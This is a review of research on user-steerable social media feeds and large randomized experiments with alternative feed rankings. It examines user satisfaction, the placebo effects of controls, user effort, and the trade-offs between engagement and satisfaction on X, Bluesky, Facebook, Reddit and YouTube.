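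People's opinions of a feed may also change after the first session. In an earlier GroupLens study, people who reviewed a single list of ten films had no measurable preference between the two types of algorithm behind the Warrior and the Wizard, and tended to dislike lists with unfamiliar films. Over the longer experiment, more people chose the Wizard, which recommended less popular films. Ekstrand and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar recommendations put people off mainly at first. People in a short trial could underrate a value-ranked feed for the same reason, or overrate it because the sliders are new and fun. Kolluri and colleagues propose a longer study to test whether people eventually return to engagement ranking.

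## Interviews and small trials of steerable feeds: what users say after using them

The experiments with value sliders did not include a satisfaction score, but people in several other studies said what they thought of a feed after steering it. Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people for 30 to 45 minutes as they tried Alexandria on their own X feeds. Each person started with one of the six lists of values the library was built from, without knowing that the full library existed. They re-ranked their feed several times, then told the interviewer how satisfied they were and which values they felt were missing. They then did the same with the full library.

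Most participants welcomed the control. Many had complained that X's recommendations seemed arbitrary or ignored what they had asked for, and that marking posts "not interested" had no lasting effect. One participant got a lot of political posts after the first re-ranking with the full library. They worked out which values might be responsible, changed the weights and noticed "a big difference".

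The list of values also gave people ideas. Many had arrived without any particular values in mind. One saw "Obedient" in the list, thought of "trad wife" videos, which promote a traditional housewife's role, and realised they did not want to see them. This is useful, but it also means that people had formed some of the preferences they expressed only a few minutes earlier.

Ten of the 12 participants preferred the full library to the single list, mostly because they could find values that were more specific or made more sense to them. This result compares two sets of controls, and everyone used the full library second, after some practice. Nobody compared their re-ranked feed side by side with X's own, although they knew X's feed well and could judge from memory. People also tend to be polite about a tool when its makers are asking the questions.

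### Describing a feed in words

With sliders, people can ask only for what the designers have listed. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, let Bluesky users describe the feed they wanted in ordinary language instead. Their system works like this:

1. The user writes a few sentences about the feed.
2. An LLM suggests where to look for posts, such as accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds. It also turns the description into short instructions, and the user can edit these and mark each one from "strongly preferred" to "never shown".
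3. The software collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days.
4. GPT-4o scores every post from 0 to 10 against the instructions, and the software removes any post that gets 0.
5. The software orders the remaining posts by a mixture of relevance, recency and popularity, which the user picks from four ready-made options.

Bonsai gathers its own posts, so it can show people things that an engagement ranking would never have sent them.

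Fifteen people used Bonsai for an average of 12 days and built 36 feeds. They liked discovering new accounts and getting rid of posts they did not want. One was pleased to see researchers' posts about their work without their posts about politics. Several were relieved that their likes no longer affected what they saw. On other platforms, they had hesitated to like a post or felt obliged to follow a colleague, knowing that either would change their feed.

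Some wishes were hard to put into words. One person could not describe their own sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it would be wrong to write this down when the people living through the conflict could not tune it out.

The study had no control group, so participants compared Bonsai with whatever they normally used. One called their Bonsai feed "way better than the Discover feed", Bluesky's default algorithmic feed, but said they could also get "a really good feed" on Twitter by being careful about what they clicked. Nine of the 15 said the only Bluesky feed they normally used was "Following", which shows posts from accounts the user has chosen. El Malki and colleagues acknowledge that Bluesky's engagement-based feeds are weaker than those of larger platforms, so the comparison may have favored Bonsai. All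 but one of the participants were academics, who may be unusually comfortable writing instructions.

The researchers separately checked whether the feeds followed the instructions. Seven people rated posts from 14 of the feeds and judged 70% of the posts relevant. Another 7% were posts that the instructions should have kept out.

Popowski and colleagues tried to improve the description itself. In their system, the user answers questions from an LLM, first about what the feed is for, then about which topics belong in it, and finally about what the posts should be like, for example in tone. After each answer, the user says how important that preference is. The software then takes a fixed pool of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, discards the irrelevant ones, and ranks the rest.

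This study was much larger than the others, with 400 people, but each took part in only one session. People who had the interview preferred the resulting feed to the one from their own first description by 48% to 29%. When they rated the top 20 posts in each feed, they liked 56% and disliked 22% in the interview feed, compared with 50% and 28% in the other. That is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked out of 20.

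However, people who had the interview gave lower ratings to both of their feeds than people who had rewritten their descriptions alone. Popowski and colleagues think the interview made people more exacting by making them consider exactly what they wanted. In their statistical model, posts in the interview feeds scored slightly below posts in the other group's first, unimproved feeds. The interview therefore helped people improve on their own first attempt, but there is no sign that it left them more satisfied than people who did not have one.

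It could also make a feed too narrow, and some people found their interview feed "extremely repetitive". Someone who had asked for posts about Star Wars got fewer of them after the interview, apparently because their other requests had diluted that one and the pool had too few posts that met them all. Neither feed in this study ranked posts by engagement.

### Controls inside the feed

People often realise what they want, or what they are tired of, when they see a particular post. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) therefore puts the controls next to the posts in a modified version of Bluesky. A user can click on an author's name or a word in a post, then move similar posts up or down or filter them out.

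In the first of two studies by Goyal and colleagues, seven people built feeds in sessions of about an hour. All seven said they felt more in control than on the platforms they normally used. They were comparing from memory, and Goyal and colleagues treat their answers as a comment on how the interface felt, not as evidence of lasting benefits.

In the second study, ten people tried three sets of controls in a single session. The posts came from the same sources each time and the software ranked them by the same method, so people were comparing the controls. None of the three feeds used engagement ranking. After each one, participants said whether they agreed with several statements:

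| Controls | Could predict what a change would do | Trusted the system to interpret them correctly | Found that the controls interfered with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: four buttons on each post, from wanting more like it to "rarely show" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Medium: also filters, requests in ordinary language and a list of the user's preferences | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
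| Full: also topic labels on posts, numerical weights, explanations and a history of changes | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With the simple controls, people could say they wanted more posts like this one, but not why. One person chose "rarely show" for posts in a language they could not read, and the system treated this as a dislike of art and design. The medium controls let people give a reason, but mostly by choosing words to match, which often failed to capture what they meant. Someone looking for academic papers got a filter for the word "academic".

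The topic labels in the full set helped the most. If a post was about both Elon Musk and podcasts, for example, a user could ask for more of one and less of the other. But no set of controls let people ask for a more varied feed, which six of the ten users wanted. One said they would like about 10% of the algorithm to ignore them.

Participants disagreed about numerical weights, the basis of value-weighted ranking. One objected that they left "the burden on my calibration", and had just set a weight without reading the number. Another missed the weights when they were gone, because pressing a plus button was easier than thinking of the right word.

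Everyone tried the simple controls first, and the researchers varied the order of the other two sets. Three of the five people who tried the medium set before the full one preferred the medium set, and four of the five who tried the full set first preferred the full set. With so few people this could be chance, but it suggests that the order may matter as much as the controls. This is also a reason for caution about Alexandria's interviews, which always used the same order.

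### A feed that asks and adjusts

Pilot's users still had to remember to use the controls. Barua and colleagues designed Compass, a browser extension for YouTube's feed of short videos, YouTube Shorts, to do more of this work for them. It is meant to help people develop reflective preferences while they watch:

1. The user names something to see more of or to avoid, such as "scientific fun facts". An LLM expands this into a list of the kinds of video that count.
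2. The software compares each upcoming video with the list, using the video's title, description and three still images.
3. When it is unsure whether a video matches, it asks the user and updates the list. It also suggests new preferences, for instance after the user dislikes a video, and shows summaries of what they have been watching.
4. It removes videos that the user wants to avoid. If fewer than 6% of the videos over two days match something the user wants more of, it searches for suitable ones, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend more. If this does not work quickly enough, it inserts some itself.

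Compass therefore leaves engagement ranking in place and steers YouTube's algorithm by supplying artificial engagement. This automates what people do when they like posts to train their feeds.

The researchers recruited 15 people through personal contacts and word of mouth. Eight used Compass and seven used a manual version, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. In the manual version, users wrote the same kinds of preferences, and the software filtered out what they wanted to avoid. When they added a preference for more of something, the software searched for matching videos and played them, but only once. To repeat this, they had to leave the feed, open a settings page and press a button. The manual version did not ask questions or suggest changes.

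| Average result | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos matching what users wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Users' rating of their control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The figure of 0.14 means that the seven people with the manual version made one change in total. One of them forgot the system existed, saying it was "out of sight, out of mind".

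These differences are large, and the study shows that a system that keeps adjusting the feed works better than one users have to operate themselves. But neither group used ordinary YouTube Shorts, so the study cannot show whether either system is better than the ordinary feed.

Part of Compass's advantage also follows from its design. It inserted 107 videos in total and repeated its background searches far more often, so its users naturally saw more matching videos. It also asked people to refine their preferences. Its users made 92 changes, 73 of them in the feed, where the software could prompt them. The other 19 are still far more than the manual group's single change, so the prompts may also have reminded people to use the settings page. There was no significant difference for videos people wanted to avoid, which both versions removed automatically.

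In the manual group, matching videos made up 20.3% of the feed and 21.0% of the watch time, so people spent hardly more time on each one than on other videos. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people using Compass watched each matching video for about one and a half times as long as the others. Their refined preferences may have described videos they enjoyed more, but Compass also asked its questions during these videos, and people may have stayed on them longer while they answered.

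The results were weaker on measures closer to satisfaction. Compass users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 15 people, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Barua and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than definitive".

### Whether a control that does nothing would please people as much

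Believing they have influenced a feed may be enough to make people like it more. *The illusion of control* (2018), by Vaccaro and colleagues, tested this with an experimental feed that had a slider for the popularity of posts. For some people the slider worked, while for others it shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked.

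Users often blamed themselves when the feed did not do what they expected, even when the slider was fake. This is a problem for interview studies, because a person who thinks they chose the wrong setting may give a tool a good review even though its software failed.

A strong placebo effect could explain much of the enthusiasm for steerable feeds. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), a team that included Vaccaro, tested the effect again with a larger and more representative group in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They recruited 762 people from a random sample of American households. Participants browsed a Twitter feed with a working slider, a fake one or none, then rated their satisfaction and sense of control.

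The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and much less than in the first study. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect. The experiment also tested four possible explanations:

- **Expectations:** people expect the slider to improve the feed, so they pay more attention to signs that it has.
- **Clicking:** people have learned to associate clicking on things with satisfaction, so any change they cause pleases them.
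- **Sovereignty:** people like having a control available, even if they do not use it.
- **Randomness:** the shuffled feed is actually better, because it is more varied or surprising.

Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, as the first explanation predicts, and the predictions of the other three failed. This is not quite conclusive, because people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

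Research on choice in general also suggests that people are not easily fooled into thinking they have control. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) report 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choosing, for example between lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get a good result unless it improved their chances. This is only indirect evidence about feeds, because expecting a good result is different from enjoying a feed.

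The placebo effect therefore seems too small to explain a large benefit, but it could explain a small one. It might also be stronger for the newer systems, because an AI that interviews people about what they want probably raises their expectations more than a slider they try in the middle of an online survey. Hsu and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt more immersed in a game after hearing that an AI was adapting it to them, even though no AI was involved.

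None of the studies of Alexandria, Bonsai, Pilot, Compass or the interview feeds included a fake control. The closest equivalent was the group in Popowski and colleagues' experiment that rewrote their descriptions without an interview. They could also have favoured the feed from their second attempt, but as a group they did not. The interview itself could still have had a placebo effect. Popowski and colleagues warn that people may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it.

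In the Compass study, both groups had working controls, so the placebo effect should have helped both. But only Compass kept displaying messages about what it was doing to the feed. These messages may have increased people's sense of control independently of what they watched.

An experiment could test how much of users' satisfaction comes from the ranking and how much comes from simply having a control. It would give one group working value sliders, a second group fake ones and a third group none, all on their usual platform. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the ranking, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of having a control. The fake sliders would still have to change the feed, perhaps by applying another user's weights, or people would soon notice that nothing was happening.

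### Whether the effort is worth it

Engagement ranking requires no effort from users beyond using the feed. Bonsai requires more, and its users disagreed about whether the results justified it. Four of the 15 put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it was worthwhile. One of them spent an extra five minutes adding particular accounts and said that this "sharpened the feed dramatically". Five were satisfied with their first feed, made few changes and saw no reason to do more. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. One of these six had asked for accounts near where they lived, which Bonsai could not find, and was happier with a second feed about print media and zines.

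People who had used other feed-building tools tended to find Bonsai easy by comparison. One said Bonsai gave them in five minutes what would have taken hours with the older tools. People used to ordinary feeds were more likely to find it hard work. Those who put in more effort generally ended up with feeds they liked better, but this does not show that more effort would help everyone, because people who were already getting good results had more reason to continue.

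Four of the ten people in Pilot's second study found a simpler set of controls more demanding than a richer one, largely because mistakes were harder to fix with the simpler set. One person excluded a dietary term and their feed went empty. With the richer set, they could exclude the topic instead of the word, and the feed filled up again.

The interviews by Popowski and colleagues also seemed fairly painless. On a scale from 0 to 20, people rated their frustration at 3.4 on average, compared with 4.0 for those who rewrote their descriptions on their own. They also felt less time pressure and reported about the same mental effort. Their main complaint was that the LLM took too long to reply.

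However, users still have to maintain the feed after setting it up. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the outdated and conflicting instructions that build up as people react to individual posts. One participant expected to spoil their feed this way and have to repair it every couple of days. Compass reduces this work by prompting people as they watch, but then they have to deal with the prompts. Its users had at most two and a half hours of sessions, so they changed a preference about once every 13 minutes. They still found Compass about as easy to use as the manual version, and they rejected fewer of its prompts over time.

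A more basic problem is that many people open a feed to relax. Five of the ten participants in Pilot's second study said curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for using one, and one said they would close the tab and open Reddit if it started to feel like work. How much effort people would accept also depended on the subject. One participant would put a lot of effort into getting a good feed of research papers, but very little into one for posts about food or travel.

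Steering therefore looks most worthwhile for people who want something specific and can't easily get it from their current feed. For everyone else, the measured gains are small or uncertain. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in another feed of their own design, which is the clearest estimate of how much they liked the posts themselves. All of these studies paid their participants, from $11 for a single session to $80 for Compass, so they show more about what people will do for a researcher than about what they would do on their own. One of Bonsai's satisfied users wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy in my social media experience", and suggested combining stated wishes with ordinary recommendations.

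## Large randomized experiments on feeds that users did not set

The trials of steerable feeds had at most 400 participants, and none had a control group that kept an ordinary engagement-ranked feed. Several larger experiments compare a new ranking with an ordinary one, including one with more than 9,000 people over six months. But the researchers chose the new ranking, usually to reduce political hostility, and participants did not know exactly what had changed. The results show how much a change of ranking can affect satisfaction, but not whether people are more satisfied when they make the change themselves.

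### What engagement ranking gives people

The simplest alternative to engagement ranking is a chronological feed. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users to one. They found no significant effect on hostility between the parties. But the users who were moved spent far less time on both platforms, as a referee notes in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with a later study of Bluesky. In Twitter's internal tests, people likewise spent more time on its engagement-ranked feed than on a chronological one.

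These results don't show whether the extra time benefited people. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a visit can get longer because the posts are better or because they make it harder to stop scrolling. Facebook's standard feed was also unusual for part of the 2020 experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that the company temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud.

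*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, comes closer to measuring satisfaction. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The study audited Twitter's existing ranking rather than testing a new one, since participants did not use a different feed for any length of time.

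Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. On a scale with three answers ("no", "indifferent" and "yes"), that is equivalent to raising the rating of fewer than one in ten tweets by one answer. But they rated engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological ones.

The engagement-ranked tweets made readers happier by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier by 0.27, and somewhat sadder and more anxious. These stronger feelings may help explain how a feed can hold people's attention for longer without showing them much more of what they want.

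X has changed its algorithm several times since 2023, so the exact figures may no longer apply. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied whether X's feed matched the values that 715 American users said they held. They attribute the mismatch to tensions between the values in the posts people engage with.

### Ranking by stated preference

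Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate a feed based on what people said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's 20 or so tweets. These tweets made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's own selection did. The tweets were also less partisan, but mainly because the simulated feed dropped tweets from the other political side.

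This study comes closer than any other large study to letting users set the ranking. But it can't show how much more satisfied users would be, because the researchers filled the feed with tweets that people had already said they wanted. By that measure, the feed could not have scored lower than either of the other feeds. A real system has to predict what people will say about posts they have not seen, and mistakes in those predictions would reduce the benefit.

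The small pool probably had the opposite effect. If someone wanted only six of their 20 tweets, the simulated feed still had to include four they didn't want. A platform could replace those four with better ones.

The researchers also tried a variation in which, if a user rated two tweets equally, the one less hostile towards the other party ranked higher. This greatly reduced hostile content compared with both ordinary feeds. It did not lower stated preference, because the software only chose between tweets with the same rating. A system with user-set weights could break ties the same way.

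### Feeds with less hostility

Two experiments tested how people feel when they see fewer hostile posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of people who had installed a browser extension. An LLM rated political posts on the eight components of anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity that Jia and colleagues had used. The software then re-ranked posts that expressed at least four of these components, about a tenth of the average feed.

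After three days with no changes, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added more of them to other participants' feeds for a week. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

Participants occasionally rated how they felt at that moment, from 0 to 100, in a short survey placed among the posts. When the extension moved hostile posts down, anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7. When it added hostile posts, both rose by similar amounts. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts also felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale.

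The change in mood seems to have been short-lived. After the experiment, the researchers asked people about their emotions on social media over the past week and found no significant differences. They did not ask whether people liked their feeds better. Feeling less angry is probably an improvement for most people, but some may want to see infuriating news because they think it is important.

About three-quarters of all participants, including those in the control groups, said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X. So a ranking may change how people feel without their noticing.

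Brady and colleagues did ask about enjoyment, in an experiment with 2,000 American Bluesky users over the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly gave each person one of three feeds:

- an engagement-ranked feed, which the researchers built to resemble those of X and Meta
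- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which moved down toxic posts and posts by extremely active users, and moved up constructive ones.

After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed did. Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research says the redesign made social media more enjoyable.

That is encouraging, but there are reasons for caution. Northwestern University does not give the size of the difference and reports it only for the weeks after the election. The *Peer Review File* shows that the analysis of enjoyment was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it as a main test of their predictions. They also used their own version of an engagement-ranked feed, which may have been less enjoyable than one a large company has spent years improving.

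It is also unclear what people enjoyed. Despite its design, the diversified feed contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement-ranked one, partly because it moved down posts by very active users, who wrote many constructive posts as well as toxic ones. After the election, the difference in toxic content between the two feeds generally shrank, but the diversified feed began to show more posts expressing positive emotions than the engagement-ranked feed. The timing is therefore at least as consistent with people enjoying the positive posts as with their being glad to see fewer toxic ones. If the positive posts explain the enjoyment, users may gain more from giving a positive weight to something they like than a negative weight to something they dislike.

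### Experiences and well-being over six months

The largest of these experiments found the opposite of Brady and colleagues' result, although the effect was very small. Stray and colleagues followed 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The control group kept each platform's own ranking, and everybody else got one of five new ones:

- Two rankings re-ordered posts by "bridging" qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved toxic posts down.
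- Two replaced political posts, either with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans or with ones that an LLM expected both parties to value.
- One added posts from 95 reliable news organisations, which made up at most 15% of the feed.

For each platform, participants reported whether in the past two weeks they had made a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen anything that affected them negatively, or seen content that was "bad for the world". The researchers combined the four answers into an index of experiences. Across all five rankings, the index was 0.038 standard deviations worse than in the control group, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.014 to 0.062.

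If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with a new ranking had a better experience than about 48.5% of the control group, compared with the 50% expected if the ranking made no difference. Few people would notice this change. The political benefit was also small. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

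The index is not quite a measure of satisfaction. Someone whose feed starts showing more news may report seeing more content that is bad for the world, because the news is bad, and still be glad to know about it. But they would probably also report learning more, which should raise the index.

The results for the individual rankings are more useful. The changes in time are in minutes a day, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p < 0.05):

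| New ranking | Experience index (standard deviations) | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging posts up | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Bridging posts up, toxic posts down | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Added news | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Posts that both parties value | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

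Only two rankings made people's reported experiences significantly worse, and both brought in posts from accounts people did not follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and challenges to people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that one of these rankings may also have removed posts people valued. The two bridging rankings used only posts the platforms had supplied. Together, they made reported experiences 0.021 standard deviations worse, which was not statistically significant.

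General well-being did not change. The researchers asked questions such as how often people had felt cheerful or woken up refreshed, and found a difference of only 0.003 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.03, so the experiment was large enough to rule out an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations or more.

However, the later months affect these averages less than the length of the experiment suggests. About 5,700 people answered the survey in the week before the election, and 3,739 answered the final one in January. By the earlier survey, the rankings that added or replaced posts had been running on Facebook for about two weeks at most. Even by the final survey, most participants had used a new ranking for only about three to four months, because the experiment began with recruitment and measuring their normal behaviour.

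### Whether less engagement means less satisfaction

If people enjoy a feed more but use it less, a platform that depends on advertising has a reason not to adopt it. The large studies are the best evidence on whether this happens, although each measured something different:

| Study | Who chose the ranking | Comparison feed | Duration | Measure closest to satisfaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
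| Milli and colleagues | Twitter | Chronological | One survey | Wanting to see more tweets like each one | 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, 0.18 lower for political tweets |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Researchers | X's own ranking | One week, after three days without changes | Anger and sadness from 0 to 100 | Anger 5.1 points lower and sadness 3.7 lower with fewer hostile posts |
| Stray and colleagues | Researchers, partly through a competition | Each platform's own ranking | Six months in total | Index of good and bad experiences | 0.038 standard deviations worse |
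| Brady and colleagues | Researchers | The researchers' own engagement ranking | Eight weeks | Enjoyment of Bluesky | Higher after the election |

None of these studies clearly showed people using a feed less and being more satisfied with it. But they also found little evidence that people have to spend more time on a feed to be satisfied with it. Twitter's engagement ranking increased the time people spent, but people barely preferred the tweets it selected. Brady and colleagues found greater enjoyment but no significant change in what people posted, liked or shared.

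Some of the evidence that engagement did not change is weak, though. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people shown fewer hostile posts shared 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. They liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers think any real effect would be small. But the experiment does not clearly rule out a fall of more than a third in sharing, which would matter a great deal to a platform.

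Brady and colleagues' results are also consistent with large changes. In response to a referee, they calculated that for most kinds of content, such as moral or emotional posts, their data could rule out only falls in engagement of more than about 50–70%, or rises of more than about 100–175%. The *Peer Review File* also explains that people rarely engaged with such posts, which makes changes hard to detect.

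Stray and colleagues had far more data on time spent. They report that the new rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7% of the average time on the platform) and Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11%), but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes (about 11%). They conclude that a platform's existing algorithm may not be the best one even for keeping people's attention.

The overall figures may be wrong. They are supposed to cover all five rankings, but they almost match the paper's separate figures for the two bridging rankings. In a simple average of all five, time spent fell by 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and rose by only 0.13 on X. The ranking that used posts both parties would value reduced time on X by half a minute. The results for individual rankings are therefore safer to rely on than the overall figures.

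Participants may also have shifted their time between platforms, since the extension changed all three at once. Time on Facebook hardly changed among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before the re-ranking. This suggests that the fall in time on Facebook came mainly from people who used both platforms, some of whom may have switched because they found X more interesting rather than because they found Facebook less interesting.

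The ranking that challenged stereotypes is the clearest example of engagement and satisfaction moving in opposite directions. People given this ranking spent about 12% longer on X, and their likes, shares and other actions there rose by 0.76 a day, from an average of about two. Yet they reported worse experiences on an index that combines all three platforms, so their experience of X itself may not have got worse. A company that looked only at activity on X would have considered this ranking a success.

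### People who left and feeds on phones

The participants who stayed to the end may have been easier to please than those who left. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 met the requirements for the analysis, which included keeping it for at least a week. Nobody's feed changed in the first two weeks, so the new rankings cannot have caused this early loss, but the results still come from people who were willing to keep the software.

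Later losses are a bigger concern, because only about 53% of the people in the analysis completed either of the follow-up surveys. The rate did not differ significantly between the control group and the others, so the comparison is probably fair. This similarity also suggests that the new rankings did not annoy many people enough to make them leave. But the researchers had promised $10 and a chance to win $500 to people who kept the extension for five months, which would have encouraged some dissatisfied users to stay.

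About a quarter of the people who qualified for Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did not finish it, again with no sign that the ranking influenced who left. Brady and colleagues removed 359 people who had missed more than three of the eight weekly surveys and 166 who had not used Bluesky in at least five of the eight weeks. Dropout was highest among people with the chronological feed, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

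Rules like these make it hard to detect when people dislike a feed so much that they stop using it, which is the worst outcome for satisfaction. When someone stayed in the study but missed a survey, Brady and colleagues filled in the average answer from people with the same feed. This is reasonable if people miss surveys because they are busy, but if they miss them in weeks when they are tired of the feed, the feed will look more enjoyable than it was. The researchers repeated their planned analyses with looser rules and reached the same conclusions, but enjoyment was not among their main planned outcomes.

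The researchers also offered to let participants keep their feed after the experiment. The number who accepted would be a useful measure of satisfaction, because nobody was paying them to use it by then.

Experiments that relied on browser extensions could not change the feeds in participants' phone apps. Stray and colleagues accepted only people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so participants could still do most of their scrolling on phones. Yet the survey asked about their experiences on each platform as a whole. If half of a person's scrolling was on a phone, and the effect is proportional to exposure, re-ranking the whole feed would have had about twice the effect, whether beneficial or harmful.

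The records of time spent also leave out phone use. The average participant used Facebook in the browser for less than six minutes a day. Someone who moved half a minute of that to their phone would appear to be using Facebook less, even if their total use stayed the same.

Piccardi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by telling participants to use X every day and only through its website. This made sure that people's answers reflected the re-ranked feed, but it also made their behaviour less natural, because participants who were losing interest couldn't show it by visiting less often. Brady and colleagues did not need an extension, because Bluesky lets outside developers supply feeds.

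None of the samples represents social media users in general. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats. In Stray and colleagues' sample, 62% were Democrats or leaned towards the party. Bluesky's users also lean to the left. Except for the audit of Twitter, all these experiments took place around the 2024 election, when feeds contained more political hostility than usual for a ranking to reduce.

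### What carries over to user-set feeds

The bridging rankings are the most relevant to value sliders because they too use a weighted sum to re-order the posts the platform supplies. They did not make people's experiences significantly worse, which suggests that a feed can differ greatly from engagement ranking and still be about as satisfying on average. But the researchers chose the weights to reduce political division, and users would presumably choose them for other reasons.

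A trial of sliders might have to be large if their effects are similarly small. By the standard formula, it would need about 10,900 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.038 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer people partly because they compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones.

The average effect of one ranking is weak evidence of what would happen if people could choose. Suppose that a ranking makes half of users more satisfied by 0.2 standard deviations and the other half less satisfied by the same amount. If everyone gets this ranking, the average effect is zero, which is what an experiment like those above would find. If people can choose, and they all choose correctly, half of them gain 0.2 and the rest lose nothing, so average satisfaction rises by 0.1 standard deviations.

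Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to the same rankings. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the new rankings worsened Democrats' experiences by 0.050 standard deviations and other people's by only 0.015. But users can benefit from these differences only if they can tell which ranking suits them.

User-set feeds also involve effort and a sense of control, which these experiments leave out. The results are therefore good evidence of the effect of the ranking itself, but not of how satisfied people would be with a feed they set themselves.

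Researchers may soon be able to study the same rankings both when they are assigned and when users choose them. According to Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, several members of Stray and colleagues' team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let Bluesky users choose or create feeds of this kind. An experiment could give some people a bridging feed at random and let others choose it from a list, then compare how many in each group still use it several months later. People who choose a feed may already be more interested in it, so the researchers would also have to randomize who gets to choose.

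## Controls on live platforms: what is offered and how much people use it

MySky, a feed open to anyone with a Bluesky account, is probably the closest thing in everyday use to ranking by values, with weights the user sets. It belongs to GreenEarth, the Bluesky project run by members of Stray and colleagues' team. The large platforms have added controls since late 2025, but most adjust topics rather than values, and the underlying ranking is still based on engagement.

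### MySky's controls

MySky's settings panel follows the order in which the software builds the feed, as DiResta and Kramer (2026) explain in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, an article for the newsletter New_ Public. The first sliders control where the posts come from. In the article's screenshot, the shares are:

- 30% from accounts the user follows
- 20% from posts that those accounts liked
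- 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before
- 25% from posts that are popular across the network.

Another slider sets how old a post can be, from a few hours to a week.

Raising one share lowers the others. If a user raises the first share from 30% to 50%, the other three lose 20 points between them, falling to about 14%, 18% and 18% if they shrink in proportion. Each slider has a lock icon, presumably so the user can hold one share steady while changing another. The value sliders on X were not linked this way, so a user could set all 19 to the maximum without realising that this favoured none of them. The extensions for X also could not change where posts came from.

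The next three sliders affect the ranking. "Engaging" sets the weight of a prediction of how likely the user is to like, share or comment on a post. "Constructive" sets the weight of a rating of the post itself. Both are at 0.5 by default, and the software combines the two into a single score. Two invented posts show what happens when a user moves the sliders slightly:

| Post | Predicted engagement | Constructiveness | Score with both weights at 0.5 | Score with engaging at 0.6 and constructive at 0.4 |
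|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry thread about a new law | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Story of how the law affected someone | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The story ranks first by default, but the thread moves to the top after the change. These sliders are more gradual than the ones on X because engagement stays in the formula. A user who wants no engagement ranking can turn down the engagement weight and rank mainly by constructiveness.

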